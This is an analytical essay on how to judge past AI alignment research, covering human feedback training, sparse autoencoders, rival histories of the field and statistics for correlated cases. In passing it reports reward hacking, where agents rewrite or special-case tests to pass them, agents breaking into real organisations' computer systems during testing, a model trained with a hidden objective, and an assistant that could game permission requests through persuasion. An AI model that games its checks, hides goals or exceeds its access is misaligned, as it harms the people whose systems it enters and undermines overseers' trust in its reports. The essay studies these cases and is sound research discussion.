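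The two sides disagree about what would have happened if nobody had developed the method early, which nobody can observe. Christiano's argument also affects grading. If developers were bound to adopt human feedback soon, early researchers did less harm by speeding up AI, but they also deserve less credit for any safety benefits that would have come anyway.

People also disagree about how much the good behaviour of today's models is evidence about more capable ones. In the 2023 discussion, some participants took GPT-4's helpfulness as a good sign, since the model usually did what its developers intended. One critic replied that GPT-4 predicts pleasant text under some conditions and unpleasant text under others, and that this is little evidence about a system able to build dangerous technology. Another imagined a personal assistant trained to ask permission before acting. If it became extremely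 persuasive, it could always ask in the way most likely to get a yes, so the rule would offer little protection. At lower levels of ability, people might see its proposals accepted more often and conclude that its plans were getting better.

The verdict on Christiano's forecast about reinforcement learning also depends on when it is graded. He judged it wrong in 2023, when developers were using relatively little of it. After reasoning models appeared, another participant asked whether he had been as wrong as he thought.

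### How verdicts on sparse autoencoders changed

Sparse autoencoders are tools for studying a neural network's internal activity. They describe that activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature matches something a person can understand. Results in 2023 and 2024 looked promising. Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

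In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples to recognise one particular thing in the network's activity. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

That same month, Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped them find it. The two results are compatible, because researchers need to know what they are looking for to use a probe, but can use a sparse autoencoder to find possibilities they hadn't thought to check.

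| Question | Human feedback, end of 2019 | Human feedback, end of 2022 | Sparse autoencoders, end of 2024 | Sparse autoencoders, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the claim true? | Yes, on simple tasks | Yes, for many ordinary requests | Partly: many features made sense to people | Partly: simpler tools did better on some tasks |
| Was the method used? | Mainly in research | Yes, in ChatGPT | Widely, in research | Yes, but one leading team had cut back |
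| Did it reduce risk? | Too early to tell | Disputed | Too early to tell | Little direct evidence |
| Did it lead to something better? | Early work on language models | InstructGPT and ChatGPT | Better tools of the same kind | Methods for tracing a model's internal steps |

These grades are rough, and other researchers might change several of them. But the table shows how the same two methods can support different lessons. A researcher who looks at use in 2022 and practical performance in 2025 will conclude that training methods beat tools for understanding models, while one who looks only for clear evidence of lower risk will find little difference between them. A grader should therefore date every verdict and choose the main question before comparing ideas.

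### Failed ideas as productive mistakes

Adam Shimi, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), argues for taking the fourth question seriously. He wouldn't have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, yet he thought the field was making progress, because researchers usually solve hard problems by correcting and combining inadequate ideas. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Computational complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, have learned more from asking why some problems are so hard than from waiting for clean solutions.

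Shimi takes the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". He also borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who looks at a weak-sounding company and asks what great success it might grow into.

He then applied this to alignment research. He doubted, for instance, that theorems about why AI systems might seek power treated the choice of goals realistically, but thought that stating the argument formally had made such gaps easier to see. The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly the idea that different minds will tend to learn the same concepts. He wasn't sure it was correct, but thought it had given researchers a new way to think about how AI could misunderstand human values.

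One reader of the post objected that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage, even if some turned out to be great, and asked whether the hidden successes had any recognisable qualities at the time. The same reader noted that a bad idea in the history of science could count as productive if it solved any important problem, while alignment researchers need to solve a particular one. Another reader argued that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, as some famous problems in mathematics turned out to be, so some people should try to prove that. Shimi later told this reader that he was open to such work.

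The objection about garbage is the most serious for anyone drawing lessons from the past. Shimi chose historical examples in which poor ideas had helped, so the examples can't show how often poor ideas help. He also expected people to redirect or abandon many of the approaches he praised. If a grader counts both success and abandonment as progress, no outcome could count against his view.

A stricter test would be to check what the later work took from the failed idea, whether it acknowledged that idea, and whether the researchers could easily have managed without it. The grader should also consider what else the researchers could have done with the time. Shimi's post helps because he wrote down what he hoped each approach would contribute. A grader can now check those hopes against what followed, with April 2022 as the cut-off date.

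### How far graders agree

Many of these verdicts depend on judgment, so two careful people may disagree. TASTE, which Baig and colleagues built to test whether AI models can judge safety research, gives some idea of how much people disagree.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals by human researchers for a research fellowship at Anthropic. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred the questions that might have prompted them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own, kept 45, and had the model write three new proposals for each. Their ten researchers scored the resulting 135 proposals. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had scored the same proposals but had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

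Overall agreement was 53% before discussion. With discussion, it rose from 59% to 68% for strongly confident judgments but fell from 49% to 42% for medium-confidence ones. Discussion therefore raised agreement only when people ended up sure of their view.

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and on the 85 they could check, other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen preference 77% of the time. These pairs were unusually clear cases, so 77% isn't a fair estimate of how often researchers agree in general. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, only narrowly better than chance.

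TASTE measures agreement about proposals, not eventual success. Nobody carried out the 135 projects to see which would succeed. If two people are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 68% would then fit two people who are each right 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But it would also fit two people who are each right only 20% of the time. If they share mistaken assumptions, they could agree even more often and still be wrong.

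Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of disagreements someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how much weight to give importance, practicality and novelty.

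People grading past ideas can correct the first two kinds of mistake by working separately and then comparing notes. Giving each of the four questions its own grade should also reduce arguments about what counts most. If two graders still disagree about whether an idea reduced risk, they should record both verdicts, since an average would hide the disagreement.

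## Testing the story that links the cases

After grading a set of past ideas, a researcher still has to explain why some did better than others, usually with a story. In one popular story, theorists spent a decade on abstract problems and produced little, and then experimenters trained ChatGPT. Other people tell very different stories about the same years, and several fit the best-known facts roughly as well.

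### Why a coherent story feels like evidence

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie tested how a story's coherence affects judgment. They gave students the evidence from a murder trial and asked for a verdict. One group got the prosecution's evidence in the order of the events, which made it easy to follow as a story, and the defence's evidence in the order in which witnesses had testified. Of these students, 78% voted to convict. In a second group, which got the two orders swapped, 31% did. Both groups had the same evidence, so the students were responding partly to how easily they could turn it into a story.

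People keep a story smooth by leaving out cases that don't fit, and research that someone decided not to do is especially easy to leave out. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a member of ACS, a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. They published none of it and carried on with theory. The member complained that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. A history of how alignment researchers sped up AI will probably leave this group out, because it produced no paper or product to mention.

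People also treat whatever came first as the cause. In a debate about whether alignment needs more theory, one participant argued that engineering often has to come first, since the steam engine appeared more than a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on his friend Joseph Black's research on heat. Each could support a general rule by choosing where to start the story.

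Finally, people give one factor all the credit. ChatGPT needed a large language model, training that made it follow instructions, a simple chat page and a company willing to release it. If any one of these had been missing, the boom that followed might not have happened. People can therefore argue that any one of the four made the difference, but the four can't each deserve all the credit.

### Four accounts of the same decade

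#### Ngo: the field gave up science and sped up AI

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In a series of essays that includes *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers largely stopped looking for deep scientific understanding and became one of the main forces speeding up AI.

Ngo's best evidence is who did the work. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable models. Geoffrey Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo also cites OpenAI's finding that its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of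 a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model to please its testers, so their preference probably exaggerates the improvement. Ngo accepted that this could reduce the figure a lot. He had also cited OpenAI's publication of its scaling laws, which describe how steadily language models improve with size, as a sign that Amodei wouldn't hold back research that sped up AI. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the results private for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo said he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author, and withdrew the claim.

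Another awkward fact is that Yudkowsky, whose scientific ambitions for the field Ngo admires, had praised an early paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise text. He liked that the researchers had anticipated that the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured when it did. Ngo apparently replied that this made the work look a little more like a reasonable bet that turned out badly, and less like a predictable mistake.

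Ngo recommends research that aims at deep understanding. He distrusts projects justified as helping alignment slightly more than they help AI development in general, because researchers can easily bend such arguments to suit what they already want to do.

#### Wentworth: the field selected for easy problems

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries to get an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying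 him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on problems like Bob's.

Wentworth thinks many people also flinch from hard problems as soon as they see no way to start, and then find a reason to do something easier. He attributes this to the field's reliance on student clubs for recruits. He advises recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

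Bob's story is plausible, but it doesn't show that the field chose badly. People would drift towards easy problems whether or not those were the right ones, so the drift isn't evidence either way. Wentworth acknowledges this, and says he is taking the field's failure as given. His account of flinching is even harder to test, because he expects people who flinch to have an excuse ready, so any defence they offer seems to confirm it.

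A later reviewer of Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* said he got some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people on a leading training programme. The reviewer also defended choosing problems partly by how likely one is to make progress. If a problem matters ten times as much as another but a researcher is fifty times less likely to solve it, the easier problem is the better choice. Wentworth's example of good practice is a conference where many people seemed to have ideas about the hard problems, but one of its organisers disagreed with his blanket dismissal of other work and called research on debate vitally important.

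#### A commenter: events vindicated Amodei and Christiano

One commenter on Ngo's series thought that the Amodei and Christiano worldview had been "resoundingly vindicated by events", though it was probably still subtly flawed. The commenter was also impressed by recent technical safety research, especially work on understanding the internals of neural networks.

The strongest support for this view is that language models kept improving with scale, without any fundamentally new theory of intelligence. Ngo agrees about that, and also thinks Christiano was right to expect a more gradual rise in AI capabilities than Yudkowsky originally did. But some other forecasts were too bold. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei and Jan Leike had expected human-level AI by now.

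The evidence about safety is more mixed. Ngo objected that AI agents had recently hacked into computer systems on their own. The commenter agreed this was a serious problem and listed several kinds of research that still seemed promising, including mathematical theories of learning and of what an agent is. Ngo replied that none of these had come from the practical approach that events had supposedly vindicated, and that at least two counted as agent foundations.

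Other people who find recent models encouraging have drawn much weaker conclusions. On the forum page *genericmodel's Shortform*, one writer noted that good behaviour had carried over to new situations better than people might have expected in 2022, even as models began to reason at far greater length. The writer called this about one bit of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, so it would move someone from 50% to 67%.

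The commenter also thought that people on all sides had undervalued the work of building language models, which gave those interested in minds and computation a rare chance to influence the world. The implied lesson is to help build the technology and study it from several directions.

#### Wei Dai: the early theorists were poor strategists too

Wei Dai, known for work on decision theory and early digital currency, thought Ngo had been too easy on the theorists. He wrote that for years MIRI had planned to have a small team, perhaps with only one philosopher, build a self-improving AI with good values. In his view, a donor who gave MIRI more money in 2016 would have been funding an attempt to do this.

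His evidence was a plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction he could find until much later, and the recollection of someone who worked at MIRI between 2015 and 2017. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system, built for a particular task. Several readers disagreed with his description of the plan.

Ngo argued that MIRI's plan had failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and MIRI never got past that step. This is a fair point about the result but a weaker defense of the plan, which would have become dangerous if the theory had seemed to work and the team had gone ahead on a mistaken version of it.

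Dai concludes that people are bad at strategy and philosophy in general, so nobody should trust a group's grand plans just because it reasons carefully about theory. Even if Dai is right that MIRI planned poorly, that is little evidence of whether its mathematics was worth doing.

### Where the accounts really disagree

These accounts share many facts. They differ mainly in what they assume would have happened otherwise, and in what they count as success.

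| Account | What would have happened otherwise | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Language models would have arrived later, leaving more time for theory | Understanding that still applies to much more capable AI, pursued honestly |
| Wentworth | Researchers with stronger technical training would have made progress on the hard problems | Progress on problems that could decide whether humanity survives |
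| The commenter | People interested in minds would have had less influence over AI | Good predictions, useful research and the benefits of AI itself |
| Wei Dai | More money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to build self-improving AI | Sound strategy as well as good theory |

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI at tasks that people can't easily check, replied to *What just happened?* that everything depended on whether alignment research had made things worse. He thought the situation could easily be worse than it is. For example, today's models mostly don't do the damage they could, and they often write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo answered that nobody can judge such alternatives reliably, and that most of what had gone better than expected was luck.

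Ngo is right that precise estimates are impossible here, but to accuse the field of advancing the opposite of its stated goals, he needs an alternative history to compare it with. One commenter noticed that people were using two different ones, one with no alignment researchers and one in which the same researchers refuse to help make AI more capable. Few people in the discussion thought that alignment would be in better shape if the field had never existed. The harder question is whether it would be in better shape if Amodei, Irving and others had spent those years differently.

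As with human feedback, if the work would have happened anyway, the safety community deserves less credit for it and less blame for speeding up AI. For instance, a commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubted that the community had made much difference to research on the inner workings of models, since companies had commercial reasons to do it themselves.

How long others would have taken also matters. The journalist Karen Hao argued that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. Ngo rejects this because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. Another participant guessed that the safety community had brought today's AI forward by two to four years at most, but did not explain how. If that is right, the dispute is about what researchers could have done with those years.

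Even an agreed delay can look good or bad depending on what people measure. Some researchers defended early progress with an argument about "overhangs", which are unused resources that would let AI improve very suddenly once someone used them. Suppose an early push brings AI close to a dangerous level in 2027, when computer chips are fairly scarce, and the next stage takes 18 months. Without the push, AI gets there in 2030, but chips are plentiful and the same stage takes six months. The later start gives people more years before the danger but fewer months to study nearly dangerous systems.

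In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people used the overhang argument to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development, leaving nothing that could slow it down later. ChatGPT also attracted huge investment in AI, some of which paid for more chips. If early progress leads people to build chips sooner, the 2027 start in the example may leave no extra time at the dangerous stage. The argument therefore depends on how much of the later growth in chips would have happened anyway, and people on both sides tend to leave that number out.

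### Being right about AI doesn't settle how to align it

Ngo distinguishes between predictions and research strategies, which helps with all four accounts. Christiano's writing about "prosaic" AI contained both. He predicted that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he also recommended a research strategy. According to *What just happened?*, events have supported the prediction so far, but that doesn't show that the strategy was right.

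The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the phrase "prosaic AI alignment". It can mean aligning AI that people have built with known methods, or aligning AI by means of known methods. A table separates the two questions:

| | Align it with known methods | Align it using new understanding of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Build AI with known methods** | Train a language model on human feedback | Use agent foundations to align a neural network |
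| **Build AI using new understanding of intelligence** | Little discussed | MIRI's early plan |

The success of language models is evidence for the top row, but it is almost no help in choosing a column, since either approach could turn out to work on a very capable neural network. Ngo thinks Christiano overlooked the top-right box because he saw understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build AI from scratch.

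A researcher needs different evidence to choose between the columns. Good behaviour that lasted as models became much more capable would favour known methods. A theoretical result that led to a better way of training or checking neural networks would favour new understanding. Ngo believes agent foundations is making important progress, but an early contributor to the field said it had little connection with the AI that companies are now building. MIRI's failure to foresee the success of deep learning doesn't settle this either, since a theory could still help align systems that its authors didn't expect.

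Some arguments for Christiano's strategy also don't depend on his prediction. Marks points out that researchers who skip the simple method can't tell whether a complicated one adds anything. If they trained a model with debate and it behaved well, the good behaviour might have come entirely from the human ratings they used along the way. Trying human feedback alone would give them a baseline. This is a good reason to study the simple method first, though it doesn't show how much effort to put into making that method work in a product.

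### Writing the opposite story

A researcher can test a story by trying to defend the opposite lesson with the same facts:

1. List the main facts with their dates before writing any story. Include at least two that don't seem to fit the lesson.
2. Write a paragraph using those facts to support the lesson.
3. Write the best paragraph for the opposite lesson. It has to account for every fact on the list. If possible, ask someone who believes it to improve it.
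4. List what would have had to be different for the outcome to flip, and note which of those things anyone can check.
5. Keep only the claims that both paragraphs need. Treat the others as open questions, since a claim can be true even if only one side has noticed it.

The history of human feedback might teach researchers to get a simple method working before they try a harder one. Researchers first used human feedback on simple simulated agents in 2017. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later applied it to language models, and it made those models easier to use. ChatGPT brought a great deal of money into AI.

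In the favourable story, researchers developed a way to steer language models before the models became very powerful. Companies that employed safety researchers were therefore the first to release popular chatbots, and everyone could study the remaining problems in real systems.

In the unfavourable story, researchers removed one of the main obstacles to selling language models. Investors then funded a race, and the harder methods of supervision, which were the reason researchers had started with human feedback, got much less attention.

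The outcome would look different if any of the following were true:

- A company with no interest in safety was about to release an equally useful chatbot. Human feedback would then deserve much less blame for the race.
- Nobody else would have released one for five years. The method would then have cost the field a lot of time.
- Training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, as Christiano believes. Human feedback would then deserve little credit or blame for ChatGPT's success.

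The third possibility is the easiest to check, because researchers can train the same model both ways and compare the results. There is also some evidence about the first two. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it, so OpenAI's lead may have been short. But people who had worked on safety at OpenAI founded Anthropic, so we can't infer from its chatbot how soon a company without that history would have built one.

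Neither "human feedback was worth it" nor "human feedback was a mistake" holds up when tested, but both stories need the claim that a method for making AI easier to control can also make it easier to sell. Marks, who defends this kind of work, says it is basically inevitable that alignment progress will speed up the commercial use of AI, and Ngo's criticism depends on the same effect. Before starting such a project, a researcher should therefore estimate how much it would help sell AI systems and decide whether the expected safety benefit is worth that.

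## Counting how many independent episodes there are

Suppose a researcher draws twenty past ideas from a dated list, grades them, and finds that the lesson "experiments beat theory" would have given good advice on all twenty. If each idea were a separate test, a worthless lesson that was right half the time would be right on all twenty about once in a million tries. This figure doesn't account for how many other lessons the researcher tried. But if all twenty ideas rose or fell because language models took off, the twenty results may count as only one test.

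Anthropologists met this problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented statistics on marriage customs from hundreds of societies. Francis Galton pointed out that some of the societies might have copied their customs from one another. If ten societies copied a custom from a neighbour, all eleven provide only one independent case for testing a theory of why the custom arises.

### Why twenty ideas can be worth two

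The effective number of episodes is how many independent cases a set of correlated cases is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of ideas and *r* is the average correlation between their outcomes, where an idea's outcome is whether the lesson was right about it. A correlation of 0 means one outcome gives no information about another, and a correlation of 1 means they always match. When language models took off, some experimental projects flourished and some theoretical ones faded. The lesson "experiments beat theory" was right about both kinds, but for the same reason.

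The formula comes from how far an average is likely to be off. If *n* independent outcomes each have variance *v* (a measure of spread), their average has variance *v* ÷ *n*. If every pair of outcomes instead has correlation *r*, the variance of the average grows to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. The effective number is the number of independent outcomes whose average would have the same variance.

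| Correlation | 20 ideas are worth | 100 ideas are worth | Upper limit for any number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, however many ideas the researcher adds. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for sources with related errors, such as experts who rely on the same data.

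At a correlation of 0.5, a lesson that is right about all twenty ideas is roughly as impressive as one that is right about two unrelated ideas. A worthless lesson would be right about both by chance a quarter of the time.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. Medical researchers sometimes assign whole groups, such as all the patients of a clinic, to the same treatment. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* considers a correlation of only 0.01 between people in the same group. With 10 people per group, the variance is 9% higher than it would be if they were independent. With 1,000, it is about 11 times as high, so each group provides only about as much information as 91 independent people.

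The table also shows that a few unrelated ideas can add more evidence than many related ones. At a correlation of 0.5, adding 80 more ideas that depended on language models raises the effective number from 1.9 to 2.0. Adding two ideas unrelated to language models or to each other raises it to 3.9, provided the researcher treats the original twenty as one group worth 1.9 cases instead of giving each of them the same weight as a new idea.

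### Guessing the correlation

A trial with many clinics can estimate the correlation between results from the same clinic by comparing results within clinics and between them. The rise of language models is the only shift of its size in alignment's history, so researchers have nothing to compare it with and have to guess the correlation between the episodes it affected.

Researchers in other fields also sometimes have to guess how correlated their cases are. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* describes a survey of 536 people from 12 groups, but the final data no longer showed who belonged to which group. The researchers therefore tried correlations within groups from 0.01 to 0.10, and found that the 536 people could be equivalent to anywhere from 100 to 373 independent ones. They noted that this showed only how much the grouping might matter.

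In alignment, guessing how much the shift affected each idea is easier than guessing a correlation directly. Suppose that language models had an even chance of taking off, and that a lesson would be right about each idea 80% of the time if they did and 20% of the time if they didn't. If nothing else connects the ideas, the correlation is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, or (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. This shortcut works when the shift had an even chance of happening and the two probabilities add up to 100%.

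| Lesson right if language models take off | Lesson right if they don't | Correlation | 20 ideas are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 11.4 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 1.5 |

A researcher can pick a low and a high value that both seem defensible and check whether the lesson looks good under each. For "experiments beat theory", the last two rows seem more realistic. If a new theory of intelligence had produced the leading AI systems, theorists would have had the money and the users, and most of the verdicts would probably have favored theory.

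Shared funders, authors and graders can raise the correlation further. For example, a grader who already believes the lesson may be biased in the same direction on all twenty ideas.

### Two lessons that met a second shift

The later move to training models as agents with reinforcement learning is a second case for checking lessons drawn from the first shift. Two of those lessons were popular. One was that researchers should stay close to current models, because the best systems available are the best guide to the systems that will matter later. The other was that old arguments about goal-seeking agents do not transfer, because they described a kind of AI that nobody was building. Those arguments, written before language models, warned of systems that pursue a goal by unexpected routes and treat human restrictions as obstacles. Language models learned mainly by imitating human text and seemed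 to have no such goals.

In 2025, developers and outside testers reported many cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. An agent asked to fix a program that failed its tests might instead rewrite the tests, or make the program recognise them and return the expected answers. In 2026, several agents that companies were testing for hacking skills broke into the computer systems of real organisations.

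People who had stayed close to current models were well placed to study this change, because they had access to the new agents and could often read the agents' reasoning in plain words. A supporter of the lesson can say that it already allowed for the change, since "current" always meant whatever developers were building at the time. A critic can reply that people adopted the lesson because they expected findings about existing models to apply to later ones. Someone who spent 2022 making a chatbot polite may have learned little about an agent that works alone for hours and earns rewards for passing tests.

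Researchers could settle much of this by listing findings about chatbots from 2022 and 2023 and checking how many hold for agents. Some good behaviour seems to have carried over. But without that count, the second shift supports staying close to current models to notice new problems early more than it supports the hope that old solutions will last.

The lesson about old arguments held up less well. The older writers predicted something very close to reward hacking when people train a system hard on an imperfect measure of success, and some people on LessWrong now think the evidence vindicates the older view as a whole. Defenders of the lesson can answer that it was about models trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching goals, so arguments about goal-seeking systems unsurprisingly apply again.

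That defence is fair only for people who stated the condition in advance. A researcher who wrote in 2022 that the old arguments would become relevant again under heavy reinforcement learning made a good prediction, while one who added the exception in 2025 was fitting a new lesson to a new case. Written forecasts such as Christiano's from 2018 can show whether someone stated the condition beforehand, but most people didn't leave any.

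The new evidence also doesn't support all of the older arguments' claims equally. It strongly supports the claim that training on a score produces unintended ways of raising it. The break-ins give some support to the claim that capable agents will get past restrictions. But none of this evidence shows that an agent has a goal of its own that it keeps from one task to the next and hides from people. One researcher made a similar distinction after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, arguing that getting better results by thinking for longer is very different from having an explicit goal that someone could locate inside the system and replace.

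"Partial refutation" therefore seems right for this lesson, which was too broad. A narrower version would be that researchers should check what a model's training rewards before deciding which old arguments apply to it. This version fits both shifts, but anyone proposing it now has already seen them.

The two shifts are also not two independent cases, because the new agents are language models with further training, and many of the same companies built them. If a lesson's results on the two shifts have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.3 independent cases.

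### What one institute's failure shows

MIRI worked on agent foundations for years and then largely gave up on it. Many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless. MIRI's pessimism probably made this conclusion more tempting, since few people want to continue work that its best-known supporters have abandoned.

MIRI's projects shared leaders, funding and a view of what a solution would look like, so their failures are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, fifty failed MIRI projects would provide no more evidence than two independent ones. The failures may also have had causes unrelated to the mathematics. One researcher whom MIRI had supported thought it had made solid contributions, but had become something of an echo chamber, deferred too much to its founders, engaged too little with earlier research and organised itself poorly. Another group might have avoided these problems.

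The failure is still some evidence against agent foundations. How much depends on how likely MIRI was to fail even if the approach could work. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that the approach is hopeless, in which case MIRI was certain to fail. If a small institute making the first serious attempt at a workable approach would fail 80% of the time, MIRI's failure raises the chance that the approach is hopeless to 56%. If it would fail only 40% of the time, the chance rises to 71%, which is still far from certain.

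People also tend to remember the result as simply a failure. Levitt and March (1988) note that organisations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. A theory that led nowhere then looks the same as one that its authors left half finished, although the unfinished one might take much less work to revive.

#### The hot stove effect

Once people abandon an approach, they stop producing the evidence that could show they were wrong to do so. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. They explore the possibility that organisations' dislike of risk and change, often attributed to culture or character, comes from the way organisations learn from experience.

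Suppose 100 funders each pay for one project using an approach that succeeds half the time. The 50 whose project fails give up, with an observed success rate of 0%. The other 50 start at 100%, pay for nine more projects each, and end up with an average of 55%. The average across all 100 funders is therefore 27.5%, although the true rate is 50%. It is too low because only the funders who continued got more results to correct their first estimate.

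The same bias appears when people keep trying an option they think is inferior but try it less often, as Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. If each disappointed funder in the example funds one more project, their average success rate rises to 25%, and the average across all 100 funders rises to 40%, which is still too low.

A field can also lose the ability to judge an approach it has dropped. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who faces a series of related opportunities. Each one they accept gives them more precise information for judging the next, while each rejection returns their information to its starting level. If the people who understand agent foundations move to other work, fewer people will be able to tell whether a new proposal fixes what went wrong before.

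Training larger language models was once an unpopular approach too. One participant in the debate over Wentworth's essay recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, and that at first the scaling laws paper went almost unnoticed and the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention. A few groups kept going anyway and so continued to produce evidence.

Agent foundations may still be a bad bet. Most abandoned ideas may deserve to stay abandoned, and finding the exceptions costs money. Theory is especially hard to retry, because good work may produce no visible results for years, and until it does, a funder can't easily tell it from bad work. But because of the hot stove effect, unfairly harsh verdicts on abandoned approaches will tend to survive, while unfairly favourable verdicts on popular ones get corrected. A few small groups with different methods and no ties to MIRI would reveal more about agent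 foundations than further study of MIRI's failure.

### What a single case can teach

Counting episodes this way treats each one as a hit or a miss and leaves out almost everything else people know about it. March and colleagues describe two ways organisations learn more from rare events. They can study an event in much greater detail, including how people made decisions as well as how things turned out. They can also simulate experience by examining events that nearly happened and working out how history might have gone differently.

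Aviation is the best argument for this approach. Airliners crash so rarely that anyone who learned only by counting crashes would learn slowly. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends treating a unique accident, or even a hazard that caused no accident, as a detailed story instead of a single data point. One crash can reveal a worn part, a confusing display and a poor training routine, and the airline can fix all three without waiting for a second crash.

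Near misses provide more cases, but people tend to treat them as successes. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley using airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a category they recognised and knew had caused accidents before. Madsen also advised airlines to look again at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but had come to accept as normal.

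An agent's break-in during a test meets both conditions, because security teams recognise break-ins and know the damage they can do. But no AI has escaped human control altogether, so near misses of that kind, which most worries alignment researchers, may be the hardest to learn from. People could also stop noticing reward hacking because it happens so often.

The objection is strong, and it defeats the idea that a researcher with two effective episodes can learn only two episodes' worth. But air accident investigators have advantages that historians of alignment lack. In *An Accident of History*, the historian of science Peter Galison considers an accident in which recorders had captured the crew's words and movements, and the American government put its full resources into finding out what happened. Even there, he asks how to combine the behaviour of machines with the practices of the people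 who used them. Much of alignment's history took place in private conversations that nobody recorded.

March and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement. March later gave a blunter warning in his book *The Ambiguities of Experience*, as quoted on the website Farnam Street. He thought that because organisations learn from small, noisy samples, what happened to them is likely to differ considerably from the underlying reality.

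#### When tracing a mechanism works

Tracing a mechanism, which means following how one thing led to another within a single case, works well when people already understand the parts. An investigator can recognise metal fatigue in one broken engine because engineers have studied it in thousands of other components, so the diagnosis relies on many earlier cases. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* makes a similar point about learning in general. Someone who sees the word "alice" reversed and capitalised can guess the rule from that one example because they already know about reversal and capitals. Nobody has comparably well-tested knowledge about why research programmes fail.

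It also helps if people can repeat the case with something changed. They can't rerun MIRI's history with different founders, but they can rerun an AI agent's task. Suppose an agent passes a coding test by rewriting it. Researchers can read the agent's written reasoning, alter the task so that rewriting the test no longer raises the score, and run both versions many times. If the agent cheats only when doing so raises the score, they have good evidence about what caused the cheating in that model, even if its written reasoning was misleading. Other models might behave differently.

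A single case is most useful for showing that something can happen. One well-documented case of an agent breaking into a real system refutes the claim that agents will never do so, but it doesn't show how often they will. Most lessons about research taste are claims that one kind of work *usually* does better than another, and a single case can't establish that, however closely people study it.

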